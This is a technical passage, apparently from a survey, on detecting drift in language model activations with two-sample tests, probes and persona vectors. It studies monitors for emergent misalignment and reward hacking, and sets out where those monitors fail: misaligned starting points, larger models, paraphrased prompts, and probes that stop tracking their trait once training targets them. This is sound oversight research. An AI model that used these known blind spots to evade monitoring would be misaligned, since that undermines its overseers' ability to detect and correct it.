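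Accuracy also gives a lower bound on the difference between $P$ and $Q$. With balanced classes, the best possible classifier has accuracy $1/2 + \mathrm{TV}/2$, where TV is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any event. A true accuracy of 55 percent thus implies that some event is at least 10 percentage points more likely under one distribution than under the other. Measured accuracy also varies between training runs, because a different random start gives a somewhat different classifier. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) separates this variation from the noise of a finite held-out set by training repeatedly and reporting the mean and spread. Keeping only the best run's held-out accuracy would raise the false alarm rate.

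### How much data to train on

Power increases with both $\epsilon$ and $n_{te}$, but using more data for training usually raises $\epsilon$ and leaves a smaller $n_{te}$. Suppose an operator has 1,000 points. If half of them are enough to train a classifier with 55 percent accuracy, testing on the other half gives a power of about 0.72. With 800 points for training and 200 for testing, the classifier would need about 58 percent accuracy to reach the same power.

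The choice of classifier involves the same trade-off. A flexible classifier can detect nonlinear differences that a simple one misses, but it needs more training data. Lopez-Paz and Oquab used a small network with one hidden layer of 20 units and saw no significant improvement from larger ones. The operator can compare any number of classifiers within the training set, as long as the held-out set isn't used to choose between them.

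Kim and colleagues derived the exact best split between training and test data for linear discriminant analysis, a classic linear classifier. The best split is half and half when there are equal numbers of old and new points, the covariance is known and the difference in means is small. Their formula implies that the 80/20 split common in machine learning would need 25 percent more data for the same power.

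### The price of using accuracy

Linear discriminant analysis projects each point onto the direction that best separates the two sample means, allowing for the covariance, and cuts halfway between them. The direct alternative is Hotelling's test, whose statistic is the squared distance between the means after the same allowance for covariance. Kim and colleagues compared the two on normal distributions with a common, known covariance $\Sigma$ and means that differ by $\delta$. Let $n$ be the total number of points, split equally, $d$ the dimension, and $\psi^2 = \delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta$ the strength of the signal. For weak signals the powers are approximately

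$$\Phi\!\left(-z_\alpha + \frac{n\psi^2}{\sqrt{32\,d}}\right) \text{ (Hotelling)}, \qquad \Phi\!\left(-z_\alpha + \frac{n\psi^2}{\sqrt{32\pi\, d}}\right) \text{ (accuracy)},$$

where $z_\alpha = \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)$. The first is the best that any test can guarantee in this setting. The second depends on $n$, $d$ and $\psi$ in the same way, so the accuracy test has the best possible rate. It loses only the constant $\sqrt{\pi}$, which means it needs about 1.77 times as much data for the same power. Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016) had already found the optimal rate in the first version of this work, which shares its title. They were surprised, because learning a classifier looks like a harder problem than deciding whether two distributions differ. (Rosenblatt and colleagues derived a penalty of at least 6.3 times from that first version. The final paper's 1.77 replaces it.)

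Accuracy tests also lose power in small samples because accuracy can take only a few values. With 20 held-out points, the p-value is 0.058 for 14 correct predictions and 0.021 for 15. A test at the 5 percent level therefore requires at least 15 correct predictions to reject, and its actual false alarm rate is 2 percent. Rosenblatt and colleagues simulated 40 points in 23 dimensions and found that tests of the means generally had more power than accuracy tests.

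Hotelling's test, however, detects only differences in means. Kim and colleagues recommend a specialized test when the analyst knows what kind of difference to expect, and a classifier when the data are plentiful and highly structured but the difference is hard to specify. Most searches for unknown drift in activations fit the second case.

### Tests on predicted probabilities

Accuracy does not distinguish a predicted probability of 0.51 from one of 0.99. Suppose a classifier gives three held-out new points probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 of being new, and gives three old ones 0.55, 0.6 and 0.65. It labels all six points "new", so its accuracy is 50 percent, even though every new point scores higher than every old one.

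There is also a theoretical reason to keep the probabilities. Let $p$ and $q$ be the densities of the old and new data, and $\eta(x)$ the true probability that a point at $x$ is new. With equal sample sizes,

$$\eta(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\eta(x)}{1-\eta(x)} = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

The odds are the likelihood ratio, and by the Neyman–Pearson lemma no test has more power against a given alternative than one based on that ratio. In *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability*, Cai, Goggin and Jiang (2019) therefore average the log of the estimated odds over one sample and set the threshold by permutation. They prove that the test is the most powerful possible in large samples if the estimated probabilities converge uniformly to the true ones, which they admit is a strong condition.

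Their experiments support the idea under less ideal conditions. One compared positive with negative film reviews after removing the 50 most telling words, such as "excellent" and "dull". With samples of 75 reviews, the probability test with a random forest had more power than the accuracy tests and MMD. In another, two 100-dimensional distributions differed only in their shape along one dimension. The random forest version again did best, while MMD and the tests built on a support vector machine did not detect the difference, so the results still depended heavily on the choice of classifier.

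A test based on ranks is more robust, because it doesn't require the probabilities to be well calibrated. For each held-out new point, the analyst computes the share of held-out old points with a lower score. If $P = Q$, these shares average 1/2. Bansal, Chen and Scott (2025), in *Conformal C2ST*, tested a statistic of this kind on images from an exact sampler and from one with an adjustable bias. At 70 percent of the full bias, the accuracy test detected the difference in 76 percent of 50 runs and the rank test in 92 percent, with the same held-out data. MMD-Fuse, a kernel test that combines several kernels, detected it in 18 percent. They then set the bias to its maximum and damaged the classifier by replacing its weights with a mixture that was 80 percent random. The accuracy test's power fell to 40 percent and the rank test's to 74 percent.

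*Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) combines ranks with cross-fitting, which holds out each part of the data in turn and trains a classifier on the rest. Every point then contributes to the test, but the classifiers share training data, so the simple binomial argument no longer applies.

### Comparison with MMD

Classifier tests and MMD overlap. If the kernel is $k(x,y) = f(x)f(y)$, where $f$ is the classifier's output, MMD is the difference between the average output on old and new points. *Adversarial Attack and Defense for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (2022) uses this equivalence to treat one kind of classifier test as an MMD test, and Liu and colleagues note that their learned kernels include such tests as a special case. Classifier tests differ in practice from MMD with a fixed kernel, which needs no training data and so can use every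 point in the test. A classifier has the advantage of learning which features matter, and it returns a percentage that is easy to understand.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared their neural network classifier with MMD on two real datasets, one of papers from a machine learning conference, sorted by subject, and one of photographs of faces with positive or negative expressions. The table gives the power in percent over 500 trials at a significance level of 1 percent.

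| Samples compared | Classifier | MMD, all pairs | MMD, linear-time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian inference / deep learning | 100 | 90.6 | 26.2 |
| Bayesian inference / learning theory | 100 | 100 | 23.8 |
| Bayesian inference / neuroscience | 100 | 95.2 | 97.2 |
| Learning theory / deep learning | 100 | 87.6 | 50.0 |
| Learning theory / neuroscience | 100 | 100 | 53.8 |
| Positive / negative faces | 99.7 | 100 | 57.8 |

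When both samples came from the Bayesian papers, the classifier raised a false alarm in 0.2 percent of trials and the all-pairs MMD in 2.2 percent, so the classifier didn't gain its power by rejecting the null hypothesis too often. But the differences were large and the all-pairs MMD was nearly as powerful, so the results don't establish that classifiers beat kernels in general. In Liu and colleagues' later experiment on digits, a kernel trained for power beat one trained as a classifier.

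### A classifier will use any cue

The main objection to classifier tests is that they are too sensitive to superficial differences. If a new version of a model writes slightly longer answers or uses more bullet points, a classifier can separate its answers from the old ones on that basis alone. Rejecting the null hypothesis is then correct, since the distributions do differ, but the difference may have nothing to do with the change the operator was worried about.

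Lopez-Paz and Oquab encountered this with image generators. On raw pixels, all their tests, including MMD, separated real from generated images almost perfectly, however good the images looked, because the generators left a faint checkerboard pattern. They then passed all the images through a network trained on natural photographs and tested its features instead. These results distinguished better generators from worse ones.

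Language models leave many such marks. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to say which of five chat models had written a response. Chance is 20 percent. They then removed one kind of information at a time and trained again:

| Input to the classifier | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Full response | 97.1 |
| Words without punctuation or formatting | 95.1 |
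| The same words in random order | 88.9 |
| Formatting only, with the text blanked out | 73.1 |
| Paraphrase by another model | 91.4 |
| One-paragraph summary by another model | 58.1 |

A classifier given only the formatting can identify the model most of the time, yet removing formatting and punctuation lowers accuracy by only two points, because the choice of words carries much of the same information. Sun and colleagues' classifier could also detect a difference in sampling settings, telling one model's most-likely-token answers from its randomly sampled ones 59.6 percent of the time. Even this modest accuracy would be more than eight standard errors above chance on 2,000 held-out responses.

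The analyst can answer this objection by finding out what the classifier used, removing that cue, and testing again. A good start is to read the held-out examples that the classifier labeled correctly with the most confidence. If the classifier is simple, the analyst can also inspect its weights. A linear model that Sun and colleagues fitted to the frequencies of words and word pairs reached 85.5 percent accuracy and identified "certainly" as typical of ChatGPT and "according to" as typical of Claude. To remove a cue, the analyst can strip the formatting, compare only answers of similar length, or have another model paraphrase everything. Each new test needs fresh held-out data, because the earlier result guided the choice of what to remove.

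This works better for ruling out one explanation than for reaching a final one. If accuracy falls to chance once length is matched, length probably explains the earlier result, provided enough data remain for a powerful test. If accuracy stays high, another trivial cue may be responsible. Removing a cue can also hide the change that matters. For example, a model's answers may get shorter because it has begun to withhold information. With activations, the cue may not appear in the text at all. A classifier can separate two models that differ only by a reparameterization, which changes the weights and activations but leaves every output the same.

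## Tracking probe scores along chosen directions

A classifier trained to separate old activations from new ones will use any difference it finds. An operator worried that a model has become less honest, for example, can instead choose a direction in activation space that correlates with honesty and test only whether activations have shifted along it. A *probe* is a direction or small classifier that estimates a chosen property from activations, and the number it outputs for one activation is the *probe score*.

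### From contrasting prompts to a score

The simplest way to find a direction is to subtract two averages. The analyst averages the activations from prompts that bring out the property to get $\bar h^+$, does the same with prompts that bring out its opposite to get $\bar h^-$, and scales the difference to length one:

$$d = \frac{\bar h^+ - \bar h^-}{\|\bar h^+ - \bar h^-\|}.$$

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, build a direction for harmlessness this way. They write five system prompts (instructions that precede a conversation) that tell the model to be safe and five that tell it to disregard safety. They pair each prompt with the same 30 questions, such as whether it is ever okay to lie, and record the activation at the last token of the input, before the model starts its answer. This gives 150 activations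 for each set of prompts. Because both sets use the same questions, the questions' subject matter largely cancels out.

The score of an activation $h$ is its projection onto the direction, $s = h \cdot d$. Suppose activations had only two dimensions and the two averages were $(4, 3)$ and $(1, -1)$. The difference $(3, 4)$ has length 5, so $d = (0.6, 0.8)$. If fine-tuning moves a model's average activation from $(2, 1)$ to $(3, 2)$, the average score rises from 2.0 to 3.4.

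A direction found by subtraction picks up everything that separates the two groups of prompts, which may include differences the analyst did not intend. The same is true of probes trained as classifiers, whose weights serve as $d$. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained such probes to separate unsafe requests from safe ones that use the same alarming words. On prompts from another source, the probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of the benign requests that sound harmful, so they evidently respond in part to how harmful a request sounds.

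### What a test along one direction can detect

With a fixed prompt set, each prompt gives one number, the new score minus the old one. The analyst can divide the average difference by its standard error, or run a permutation test that randomly flips the signs of the differences, which is equivalent to swapping the old and new labels within a prompt. Seven directions give seven numbers per prompt, which is few enough for Hotelling's test. The analyst doesn't need to hold out any data, because the direction comes from the old model and the contrasting prompts, before anyone looks at the new model.

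However, the test has no power against changes perpendicular to the chosen direction. As Tsatsos notes, movement perpendicular to a probe's weights leaves its score unchanged. In the two-dimensional example, a shift of $(4, -3)$ is five units long but changes the score by $0.6 \times 4 - 0.8 \times 3 = 0$.

Between these extremes, power depends on the angle $\theta$ between the direction and the average shift $m$ of the activations. If the score differences have standard deviation $\tau$ over $n$ prompts, a one-sided test has power of roughly

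$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\|m\|\cos\theta}{\tau} - z_\alpha\right).$$

With 115 prompts, a shift a quarter as long as $\tau$, and a significance level of 5 percent, the test has power 0.85 if the shift points along $d$, 0.38 if it is 60 degrees off, and 0.05 if it is at a right angle to $d$. In the last case, the test rejects only as often as it would with no shift.

In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 1/64. A single direction would therefore be a poor bet if fine-tuning moved activations at random. There is some evidence that it doesn't. Nghiem and colleagues took the average shift in each of 12 fine-tuning runs per model and looked for the axis along which the shifts varied most, the first principal component. It accounted for 37 to 78 percent of the variance, depending on the model, against at most 24 percent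 in nearly all simulations with random shifts of the same size. (The first five components covered at least 97 percent, but 12 runs on only four datasets could hardly have spread over many more.)

Like any comparison of means, a test on average scores also misses changes in the shape of their distribution. Any two-sample test, including MMD, can be run on the individual scores to check for these changes, and MMD's bandwidth is much easier to choose in one dimension. Averaging the activations first, as Nghiem and colleagues do, gives the same average score but discards the information about the distribution's shape.

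### Single transcripts and the distribution of scores

Many probes are instead used to flag individual transcripts, which requires no comparison with an older version of the model. The probes in Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) detect when a model games its task, for instance by reasoning about hidden tests or copying a memorized solution. They use a difference-in-means direction computed from synthetic code examples. Goodfire found reward hacking in 50 to 96 percent of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. When reward hacking is this common, one more flagged transcript is little evidence of drift, but a change in the share of flagged transcripts between two versions would be informative.

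Comparing average scores and flagging individual transcripts detect different kinds of change. Suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and an operator flags the top 1 percent. If the whole distribution then moves up by 0.2, flags rise from about 10 to 17 per 1,000 transcripts, which could easily be chance, but the averages of 1,000 old and 1,000 new scores would differ by about 4.5 standard errors. If instead one transcript in 10,000 scores ten standard deviations above the rest, the average rises by only 0.001, but flagging individual transcripts would find it.

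Tracking also works with features nobody chose in advance. A *sparse autoencoder* is a network that learns a large set of features and represents each activation as a combination of a few of them. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) passes the activations of every checkpoint through one fixed autoencoder and records each feature's average activation and the share of examples on which it is active. The change in the average from the first to the last checkpoint shows which features training strengthened or weakened. With thousands of features, some will appear to move by chance, so this method works better for suggesting directions than for testing them.

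### Persona vectors and trait directions

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced *persona vectors* in 2025 to monitor, predict and limit changes in a model's character during fine-tuning. A persona vector is also a difference between average activations, but these are taken from the tokens of the model's answers. Nghiem and colleagues rebuilt the "evil" vector from the published prompts. For each model, they generated 1,000 paired evil and helpful responses, kept the coherent pairs that showed the intended trait, and subtracted one average from the other. They then compared the vector's usefulness with that of seven directions of their own.

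The test case was *emergent misalignment*, broadly harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. A model trained on insecure code or bad medical advice may go on to recommend dangerous actions in unrelated conversations. Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2) with LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights alone. Their monitor works as follows:

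1. Before fine-tuning, extract directions for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (acceptance of correction), sycophancy and confidence.
2. Every 10 training steps, run 115 neutral prompts through the model, average the activations at one layer, and project the average onto each direction.
3. Subtract the scores from before fine-tuning and divide by the length of the original average activation, which differs about 80-fold between models.
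4. Feed the seven numbers to a random forest, a predictor that averages many decision trees, and raise an alarm if it predicts a misalignment rate above 6 percent.

Training the random forest required measured misalignment rates. Each checkpoint answered 72 open questions, and GPT-4o graded the answers for alignment from 0 to 100. The misalignment rate is the share of gradable answers that scored below 30, and a checkpoint counts as dangerous if this rate exceeds 6 percent. If all 72 answers are gradable, a checkpoint with four answers below 30 counts as safe and one with five counts as dangerous, so chance will decide some labels near the threshold.

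The monitor's training data came from 48 runs on insecure code, a mixture with a few harmful requests, bad medical advice, and school mathematics. The test data were 468 checkpoints from 36 runs on three other datasets, which contained number sequences with sinister associations, risky financial advice, and subtle misinformation. The monitor missed 4 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8 percent) and raised false alarms on 5 of the 251 safe ones (2.0 percent). Resampling whole runs, which accounts for the dependence between checkpoints from the same run, gives 95 percent intervals of 0.4 to 3.6 percent for misses and 0.4 to 4.4 percent for false alarms.

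A false alarm means something different here than in a two-sample test. The activations had changed at nearly every checkpoint, so rejecting "no change" would have been correct. The monitor instead checks whether the change resembles those that came with misalignment in earlier runs, and its alarm mostly came at the same checkpoint where the behavior appeared.

The table compares several things a monitor could read from the same checkpoints.

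| What the monitor reads | Dangerous checkpoints missed (%) | False alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Persona vector for evil | 3.7 | 25.5 |
| Seven principal components of the shift | 18.0 | 2.0 |
| Length of the average shift | 24.0 | 2.0 |
| 256 sparse autoencoder features | 31.8 | 19.9 |
| Training loss | 47.0 | 15.9 |

The miss rate was 36.9 percent with seven directions for unrelated qualities, such as humor, formality and warmth, and 43.9 percent with seven random directions. So using seven scores doesn't by itself explain the good result.

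The persona vector ranked checkpoints well. Its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous checkpoint scores higher than a randomly chosen non-dangerous one, was 0.939, compared with 0.989 for the seven traits. Shifts along the persona vector therefore matched the change in behavior fairly closely, but they led to many false alarms at the 6 percent threshold. The version in the table uses a linear model. A random forest on the same shifts cut false alarms to 8.4 percent and missed 14.7 percent of dangerous checkpoints.

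The length of the average shift had an AUC of 0.959, higher than the persona vector's, despite missing 24 percent. Much of the seven traits' advantage in the table therefore comes from a better-placed alarm threshold, and a smaller part comes from better ranking. The choice of predictor also mattered. A linear model on the same seven traits missed 16.6 percent and raised false alarms on 21.1 percent.

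The seven directions overlap, so their scores are not separate measurements of character. One axis, toward less harmlessness and helpfulness and more power-seeking, accounts for 78.6 percent of the variance in the scores. A monitor using only the scores for honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility made the same decisions as the one using all seven. Nghiem and colleagues treat the traits as a joint coordinate system.

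### A matched benign control

Any fine-tuning moves activations, so a monitor could score well just by detecting heavy fine-tuning. A *matched benign control* is a model fine-tuned in the same way on harmless data. Nghiem and colleagues built one from a dataset of first-person stories that endorse reckless behavior in extreme sports, using GPT-4o to write a safety-conscious replacement for each story from the same prompt. They then fine-tuned each of the four models on 1,000 reckless stories and, separately, on the 1,000 matching careful ones, with three random seeds each. Both sets of runs used the same prompts and training settings, so they differed only in the stories.

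Models trained on reckless stories ended with misalignment rates of 7.4 to 26.4 percent, compared with 0 to 0.5 percent for those trained on careful stories. But the careful stories still moved the trait scores 72 percent as far as the reckless ones in Llama and 65 percent as far in Qwen. Llama's scores moved farther with careful stories than any of the other three models' scores did with reckless ones, even after scaling by the length of each model's activations, so no single limit on distance could have separated harmful from harmless runs across these models.

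Without retraining, the monitor missed 6 of 96 dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 2 of 216 safe ones. All six misses had measured rates between 6 and 8.3 percent, close enough to the cutoff between safe and dangerous that their labels are doubtful. Four of the six were from Qwen, which had only eight dangerous checkpoints. The linear version of the monitor raised a false alarm on every safe Mistral checkpoint.

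This is the best evidence that trait scores contain information about harm and not only about the amount of training. But it covers only one dataset, and the careful and reckless stories differ in tone as well as in what they recommend, so the scores may partly reflect tone. A stricter control would use harmless data that sound reckless.

### Where the calibrated monitor failed

The monitor needs earlier examples of dangerous fine-tuning. In the main test, all the dangerous checkpoints came from financial advice and misinformation, which are similar to the bad medical advice in the monitor's training data. When Nghiem and colleagues removed the medical data, the monitor missed 85 percent of dangerous medical checkpoints in Llama and all of them in Qwen and Gemma.

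They also removed every kind of harmful advice from the training data and tested on advice alone. With the extreme sports runs in the training data, the monitor missed 7.6 percent of dangerous checkpoints. Without them it missed 68 percent, including every dangerous checkpoint in three of the four models. Those three had 3, 0 and 0 dangerous training checkpoints left. The fourth, Mistral, still had 65, and the monitor missed 1.9 percent of its dangerous checkpoints. This makes sense because a random forest averages the rates it has seen, so it cannot predict a rate above 6 percent if all its examples are below that. The monitor seems to need some dangerous examples, though not necessarily of the same kind.

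Other failures came from changes in the model or the training:

- **Full fine-tuning.** When training adjusted all weights, a monitor built on LoRA runs missed 21.7 percent of dangerous checkpoints. The AUC was still 0.93, so the ranking held up better than the threshold. The scores leveled off within 10 steps, compared with about 60 under LoRA.
- **A larger model.** A random forest trained on the four smaller models missed all 55 dangerous checkpoints of Qwen 2.5 14B. Training on that model's own runs cut this to 16.4 percent. On Phi-4, also with 14 billion parameters, the transferred monitor missed none and had 7.4 percent false alarms, and nothing obvious would have told an operator in advance which of the two to expect.
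- **A misaligned start.** On models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began, the monitor never raised an alarm. It measures movement from the starting point, so misalignment already present there probably drops out in the subtraction. Retraining didn't give a reliable monitor. With the line between safe and dangerous set at 5, 10 or 15 percent, the retrained version raised an alarm on every safe checkpoint, and higher settings reduced false alarms at the cost of more misses.
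- **Longer training.** Over 626 steps of harmless instruction training, an alarm based on movement along the main axis fired on about 69 percent of checkpoints. Adding the number of training steps as an input reduced this to at most 2.8 percent in each model, with no misses on dangerous runs of the same length.

When GPT-4.1 merely paraphrased all 70 system prompts used to find the directions, the AUC fell only from 0.989 to 0.984, but misses at the same threshold rose from 1.8 to 8.8 percent. An operator would have to recalibrate after almost any change to the setup, and calibration takes the most work because it requires deliberately harmful training runs and graded answers.

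### Whether an old probe keeps its meaning

So far we have assumed that a direction from the old model still corresponds to the same property in the new one. Recent measurements of how well old probes separate examples in updated models have had mixed results.

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes for harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private information and refusal on two models, then applied them unchanged after twelve kinds of update. Quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits, lowered the AUC by 0.05 or more in only 1 to 3 percent of cases. Fine-tuning with LoRA or its variants lowered it that much in 43 to 54 percent. Probes retrained on the updated model recovered most of the loss, so the information was usually still in the activations but no longer lined up with the old probe.

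Tsatsos found much more stability than Duan, under what looks like a heavier intervention. The updated models were chat models and reasoning models trained from the same base, and the direction separating unsafe from safe prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. On XSTest, the prompt set used for training, the old probe's AUC still fell by at most 0.011 and rose by at most 0.027. The two results disagree less than they appear to, because Duan's refusal probe also used XSTest and lost 0.05 or more in only 8 percent of cases, compared with 57 percent for the privacy probe. Tsatsos also picked the best layer for each model and averaged over eight tokens, while Duan read six fixed layers at one token. How long a probe lasts seems to depend heavily on the property and on where one reads it.

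If every score rises by the same amount, the AUC stays the same because the ranking does, but the average score, which a drift monitor follows, rises. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how often this happens with public model releases. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1 percent of benign prompts, then replaced the model. In the worst case, the share of benign prompts flagged rose from 1.01 to 15.12 percent, but no AUC changed by more than 0.006 in any of the 18 comparisons.

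The share of benign prompts that were flagged at least doubled in eight of the first nine comparisons, most of which were between a base model and its chat version. In the second nine, between successive chat models or stages of their training, the share at least doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. The prompt format also differed between the two groups, so the kind of update may not explain the contrast. Moving one unchanged model to a different type of processor changed the share by less than 0.3 percent of its value, so hardware did not cause the shifts.

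Shire and Kim also applied the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the share of scores below each possible value, to the scores of stored benign prompts. It detected most of the harmful shifts, but it also rejected in 46 percent of the cases where the share of flagged prompts had neither doubled nor halved. The distribution had presumably changed in those cases too. A purpose-built check, which estimates the new share of flagged prompts from the mean and standard deviation of the scores, detected 92 percent of the harmful shifts and flagged 10 percent of the others. Resetting the threshold on the same benign prompts repaired the probe without new labels.

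That repair suits a probe that flags prompts, but in drift detection it would erase the shift in average score that the operator wants to measure. A rise in the average may be a meaningless offset or a real change in the trait. An operator can run the original contrasting prompts through the new model to see whether the old direction still separates them. If it does, and both groups' scores have risen together, the cause is still unclear, because a model that has become more power-seeking under all instructions would produce the same scores. Retraining the probe doesn't resolve this, since the new probe has its own zero point and scale. The operator has to compare the shift with the model's behavior, or at least with the shift that harmless fine-tuning produces.

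A fall in AUC can be just as ambiguous. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on synthetic documents that present invented things as real. On Qwen3-14B, the AUC of an old truth probe for separating real from fictional entities fell from 0.84 to 0.65. The probe might have become outdated, but it may also have been detecting real confusion in the model, which now gave Tyrell Corporation, a company from fiction, a 53 percent chance of being real, up from 3 percent. On Llama-3.3-70B, the old probe's AUC fell only from 0.84 to 0.82, even though the average difference between the probabilities the model gave real and fictional entities of being real shrank from 86 to 50 percentage points. An old probe's ranking can therefore stay almost the same when the model's answers change a lot.

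Features from a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model raise the same problem. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned a small Gemma model on several tasks and compared activations before and after. Their cosine similarity stayed at 0.96 or higher, but when Chopra passed both sets through such an autoencoder, the similarity of the resulting features fell as low as 0.557. Chopra takes this as a sign of substantial change that raw activations hide. The contrast probably exaggerates the change, because a few coordinates with very large values can keep a raw cosine high, and an autoencoder switches features on and off at thresholds, so a small movement near a threshold can change which features appear. Without a measure of how much of this change affects behavior, the lower figure is better evidence that the features are sensitive than that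 the change is important.

None of these updates trained the model on the probe score itself. When training does target a monitored score, the score can stop tracking the trait, as happened with a frozen probe in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026).

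## What high dimensionality does to the tests

A probe score is a single number, so a test on it works about equally well whether the layer has 10 coordinates or 4,096. Tests on whole activations lose power as the number of coordinates grows, if the number of samples and the length of the shift stay fixed. Reddi and colleagues dispute the belief that MMD tests avoid this loss, which they attribute partly to confusing estimating MMD with testing whether it is zero.

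### Estimating MMD and telling it from zero

With $n$ points per sample, the error in estimating squared MMD shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the bound on this error doesn't contain the dimension $d$. It is tempting to conclude that the test works equally well in any dimension. But the true MMD can shrink as the dimension grows. Take two normal distributions with variance 1 in every direction and means one unit apart. With a Gaussian kernel and a bandwidth of $\sqrt{d}$, about what the median heuristic picks, Reddi and colleagues' approximation gives

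$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 \approx \frac{1}{e\,(d+2)}.$$

The true MMD is about 0.03 in 10 dimensions and 0.00009 in 4,096. An estimation error of 0.001 hardly matters in 10 dimensions, but in 4,096 it is eleven times the true value. With much narrower kernels, MMD shrinks exponentially with the dimension.

The test's power depends on the ratio of the true value to the noise in its estimate, so a smaller true value would not reduce power if the noise shrank equally fast. In this example, the true value falls roughly as $1/d$ but the noise only as $1/\sqrt{d}$, so the ratio falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{d}$.

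### Fair alternatives

A simulation can show almost any relation between power and dimension, depending on how the difference between $P$ and $Q$ changes as coordinates are added. Suppose $P$ is a standard normal. The mean of $Q$ could be $(1, 0, \dots, 0)$ or $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$, which are the same in one dimension. Gretton and colleagues used $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$ in their main paper on MMD and found that dimension had little effect on power. In another paper from the same year, Gretton and a different group of coauthors used $(1, 0, \dots, 0)$ and found that power fell quickly as dimension increased.

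Reddi and colleagues call a sequence of alternatives *fair* if the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence stays constant as the dimension grows. This is the average log likelihood ratio,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim P}\left[\log \frac{p(X)}{q(X)}\right],$$

or the average evidence that one observation from $P$ gives for $P$ over $Q$. For two normal distributions with variance 1 in every direction, it is half the squared distance between the means. The mean $(1, 0, \dots, 0)$ gives a divergence of 0.5 in every dimension, so it is fair. The mean $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$ gives $d/2$, or 2,048 with 4,096 coordinates, so the problem gets easier with each coordinate.

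Reddi and colleagues found that power fell with dimension against fair alternatives with shifted means. Power also fell with dimension, again at every bandwidth, when the means were equal and one coordinate had variance 4 instead of 1.

Fairness is a convention for comparing tests, and real drift may not satisfy it. For example, if fine-tuning changes most coordinates of a layer, a wider layer may contain more evidence of the change.

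### A worked example

Take 500 old and 500 new activations with independent coordinates of variance 1, and suppose that drift has moved the mean by a vector $\delta$ of length 0.5. The test statistic is the squared distance between the two sample means. Even without drift it averages $2d/n$, because the sample means differ by chance in every coordinate. The shift adds $\|\delta\|^2 = 0.25$. The standard deviation of the statistic without drift is $\sqrt{8d}/n$, so the signal, measured in standard deviations of the noise, is

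$$S = \frac{n\|\delta\|^2}{\sqrt{8d}}.$$

For weak signals, the power is approximately $\Phi(S - z_\alpha)$, according to *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs*. At the 5 percent level this gives:

| | 10 coordinates | 4,096 coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Average statistic without drift | 0.04 | 16.4 |
| Added by the shift | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Standard deviation of the noise | 0.018 | 0.36 |
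| Signal $S$ | 14 | 0.7 |
| Power | nearly 100% | 17% |

In 4,096 dimensions the operator would need about 1,800 activations per sample, instead of 500, for a power of 80 percent.

Suppose the operator has a probe whose direction matches the shift. The difference between the average scores has a standard error of $\sqrt{2/n} = 0.063$, so a shift of 0.5 gives a signal of about 7.9 in either case. Even a poor probe can beat the full test in 4,096 dimensions. If its direction is 85 degrees away from the shift, a one-sided test on its score still has a signal of 0.7. A random direction typically has a cosine of 1/64 with the shift, which gives a signal of only 0.12.

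MMD loses power in the same way. *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* proves that, for differences in means, MMD with a Gaussian kernel has the same power in high dimensions as the test above if the bandwidth is well above the median heuristic's choice. Simulations suggest that this also holds with the median heuristic's bandwidth. No test can guarantee more power in this example if the direction of the shift is unknown, so the loss comes from having to search every direction at once.

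High dimensionality can also make changes other than a shift in the mean harder to detect, because all points become almost equally far apart. The squared distance between two independent points in the example averages $2d$ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{8d}$, which is 20 ± 9 in 10 dimensions and 8,192 ± 181 in 4,096. *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* (Chakraborty and Zhang, 2019) shows how this affects the energy distance, a relative of MMD that uses plain distances instead of a kernel. In high dimensions, the energy distance detects only differences in the means and in the total variance. If fine-tuning made two coordinates correlated without changing the mean or variance of either, the energy distance would miss the change. The paper proposes a replacement that can also detect differences in the distributions of small groups of coordinates.

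### Large coordinates

Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, and a few of their values are enormous. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports some values 100,000 times larger than others. In LLaMA2-7B, these large values occur in two fixed coordinates, at the first token and at the first period or line break, and stay nearly constant whatever the input.

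Averaging over tokens can make a constant value, which would otherwise cancel out of a comparison, vary with conversation length. Suppose a coordinate is 1,000 at the first token and close to 0 at all others. Its average is about 2 over a conversation of 500 tokens and about 1 over one of 1,000. A test on averaged activations might then detect only that conversations have become shorter. Leaving the affected tokens out of the average avoids this. Very large values can also corrupt saved data. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes activations that exceeded 65,536, roughly the limit of a common 16-bit number format, and became infinite.

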